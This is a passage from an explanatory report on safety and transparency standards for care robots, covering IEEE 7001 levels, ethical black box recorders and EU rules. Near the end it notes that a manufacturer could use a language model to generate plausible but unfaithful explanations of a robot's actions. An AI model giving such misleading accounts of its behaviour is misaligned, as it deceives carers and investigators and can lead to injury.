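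In 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. The system is a plan for which standards to write and how they fit together. It covers common terms, computing, components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. It can lead to requirements on recording or explanation, but doesn't itself require manufacturers to make their humanoid robots explain anything.

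### Standards for safety and for transparency

The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and robots that transport people. It excludes medical devices. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more generally.

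The standard addresses hazards one at a time, including batteries, sharp edges, moving parts, navigation errors and wrong autonomous decisions. Manufacturers must reduce each risk through the design if they can, then through protective measures, and finally through information for users. A robot that moves too quietly might need a sound or a light so that people notice it. The standard covers warnings and manuals, but doesn't require a robot to explain a particular action.

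In 2021, the engineering association IEEE approved a standard specifically for explanation, IEEE 7001. It is voluntary and covers autonomous systems in general. It distinguishes five groups with different needs: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. The buyer or designer, rather than the standard, chooses which level a robot must reach for each group, and an assessor can then check the robot against it. The table paraphrases the levels for users and adds examples from a care home.

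| Level | What users get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with sample situations | A manual that describes what the robot does at a closed door |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which staff practise with a blocked lift |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | An answer to "Why did you stop?" |
| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | An answer to "What would you do if I fell?" |
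| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the situation | More detail for a temporary nurse than for a regular one |

Levels 1 and 2 cover what a robot can do, and explanations of particular actions begin at level 3. Records come up mainly in the levels for investigators, which deal with things such as data recorders. A care home could reasonably ask for level 3 for its staff and a high level for investigators, without paying for a robot that talks constantly.

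To reach level 3, a robot needs a button or a spoken command, a record of its recent actions and their causes, and software that turns that record into a sentence staff can understand. The patrol robot with the "explain me more" button comes fairly close. A robot with a separate planner and a log for each module could also reach level 3. For a robot run by a vision-language-action model, the only material for an explanation is the model's reasoning trace, if it produces one.

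An assessor can easily check whether the robot has such a button and answers promptly, but checking whether the answer is true is much harder. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Winfield, Booth and colleagues who worked on the standard, defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Applied strictly, this definition rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. But the standard's levels don't set a test for whether an explanation meets the definition, such as editing the trace and watching whether the arm moves differently.

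### The ethical black box

In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, called an ethical black box. It is a device or software module that securely stores sensor data, motor commands and the control system's decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for it. The box makes no ethical decisions itself, as *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering* (Kunze, Gunes and colleagues) explains. Its proponents call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

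Investigators would use the recorded data alongside interviews with witnesses. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes plans to test this in three staged accidents, with an assisted-living robot, an educational toy and a driverless car. Volunteers would play the people in the accident, the witnesses and the investigators. The authors believed it would be the first experiment of its kind with social robots. The paper reports no results, so it doesn't show whether investigators identify the right cause more often with a recorder than without one. Testing that would require giving the same accident to several teams and withholding the recording from some of them.

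Raw logs are hard to read, so Kunze and colleagues propose letting investigators query them in ordinary language. In their invented dialogue, a robot arm has injured someone. The investigator learns that the arm was doing an assembly task, that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29, and that sensors detected anomalous forces at 10:34. Another of the robot's answers is that it performed the task alone. That may be true of the task, but an investigator who relied on that answer could conclude that nobody else was present. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the language model reasons properly from the data it retrieves. Investigators would do better to use the conversation to find the relevant log entries, and then read those entries directly.

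### Two questions about one accident

In the example of the resident's wrist, suppose her hand was resting on the table, the robot's arm was moving towards it at half a metre per second, and the arm needed 10 centimetres to stop. The recorder contains three relevant entries. The second row of the table is the investigator's own calculation.

| Time before contact | Distance from the hand | Event |
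|---|---|---|
| 0.80 s | 40 cm | The person detector reports a hand |
| 0.20 s | 10 cm | Last moment at which a stop command would prevent contact |
| 0.10 s | 5 cm | The safety software orders a stop |
| 0 s | 0 cm | The force sensor registers contact |

The investigator can tell from the log whether the robot detected the hand in time to stop. The safety software had 0.60 seconds to react and took 0.70. If the clocks agree and the distances are accurate, the detector worked and the delay came after detection. The manufacturer can fix that delay without knowing why the policy acted as it did.

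The resident might also ask why the arm was heading for her hand when the cup stood 20 centimetres to the left. If the policy was learned, at least three explanations are possible. It may have misidentified her hand as the cup, aimed at the cup but misjudged its position, or followed a path from its training to a place where cups usually stood. All three could produce the same movement and the same log entries, and a trace that reads "picking up the cup" would be consistent with each.

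According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a recorder of internal states would let investigators discover exactly why a robot made an incorrect decision. This claim was about a robot with an ethical governor, a separate module that reasons about which actions are acceptable. If the governor uses explicit rules, its recorded states may well show the reason for a decision. If the robot uses a learned policy, recording every activation gives investigators millions of numbers that don't by themselves explain the decision.

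The investigator could learn more by rerunning the policy on the recorded images, first with the hand edited out and then with the cup moved. If the arm still goes to the same spot without the hand, the policy probably didn't mistake the hand for the cup. If moving the cup also makes no difference, the most likely explanation is that the policy was repeating a path from training. Editing the images may cause new errors, so the result would be strong evidence rather than proof.

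To replay a robot's movement, an investigator needs the camera images, the instruction, the arm's position and the exact version of the policy. A policy like π0.5 starts each movement from random noise, so an exact replay also requires that noise. Without it, the investigator can run the policy many times and see how often each movement occurs. An ordinary event log contains little of this data. The Machinery Regulation's record of software versions might not help, because it covers safety software, and a manufacturer may not classify a policy that fetches cups as safety software.

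Storing everything would be impractical. Two cameras that each save ten 100-kilobyte images a second produce 2 megabytes a second, or 173 gigabytes a day. Over the six months for which the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs, that would add up to about 31 terabytes, including pictures from inside people's bedrooms.

### Can robots comply, and must they tell the truth?

Most of these requirements concern manuals, stop buttons and event logs, which manufacturers can provide with existing technology. It is harder to judge whether a learned policy meets Article 13's requirement that deployers can interpret a system's output. Harmonised standards will probably define how interpretable the output must be.

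The machinery rule on planned actions is more demanding. A robot can usually announce what it is about to do, and one with an explicit planner can also give a reason from its plan. If a robot runs on a learned policy alone, nobody can yet reliably explain why it makes every movement during ordinary use.

None of the EU provisions discussed here expressly requires an explanation of a robot's action to be faithful, or sets a test for faithfulness. Article 13 requires correct instructions, but these describe the robot in general rather than a particular action. A manufacturer could therefore try to satisfy the machinery rule with a language model that produces a plausible reason for whatever the robot's policy does. If such a reason led a carer to put a hand in the wrong place and get hurt, the manufacturer might have breached its general duty to reduce risks, but that duty would not have prevented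 the injury.

When the Commission writes the new machinery requirements, it could require records that are more useful than a one-sentence explanation. A robot could hold the last minute of its images, instructions, random noise and policy version, and save them only when its force sensor registers an unexpected contact or someone presses the stop button. At 2 megabytes a second, the images from each incident would take up 120 megabytes. The manufacturer would also have to keep every old version of the policy in a form that still runs.
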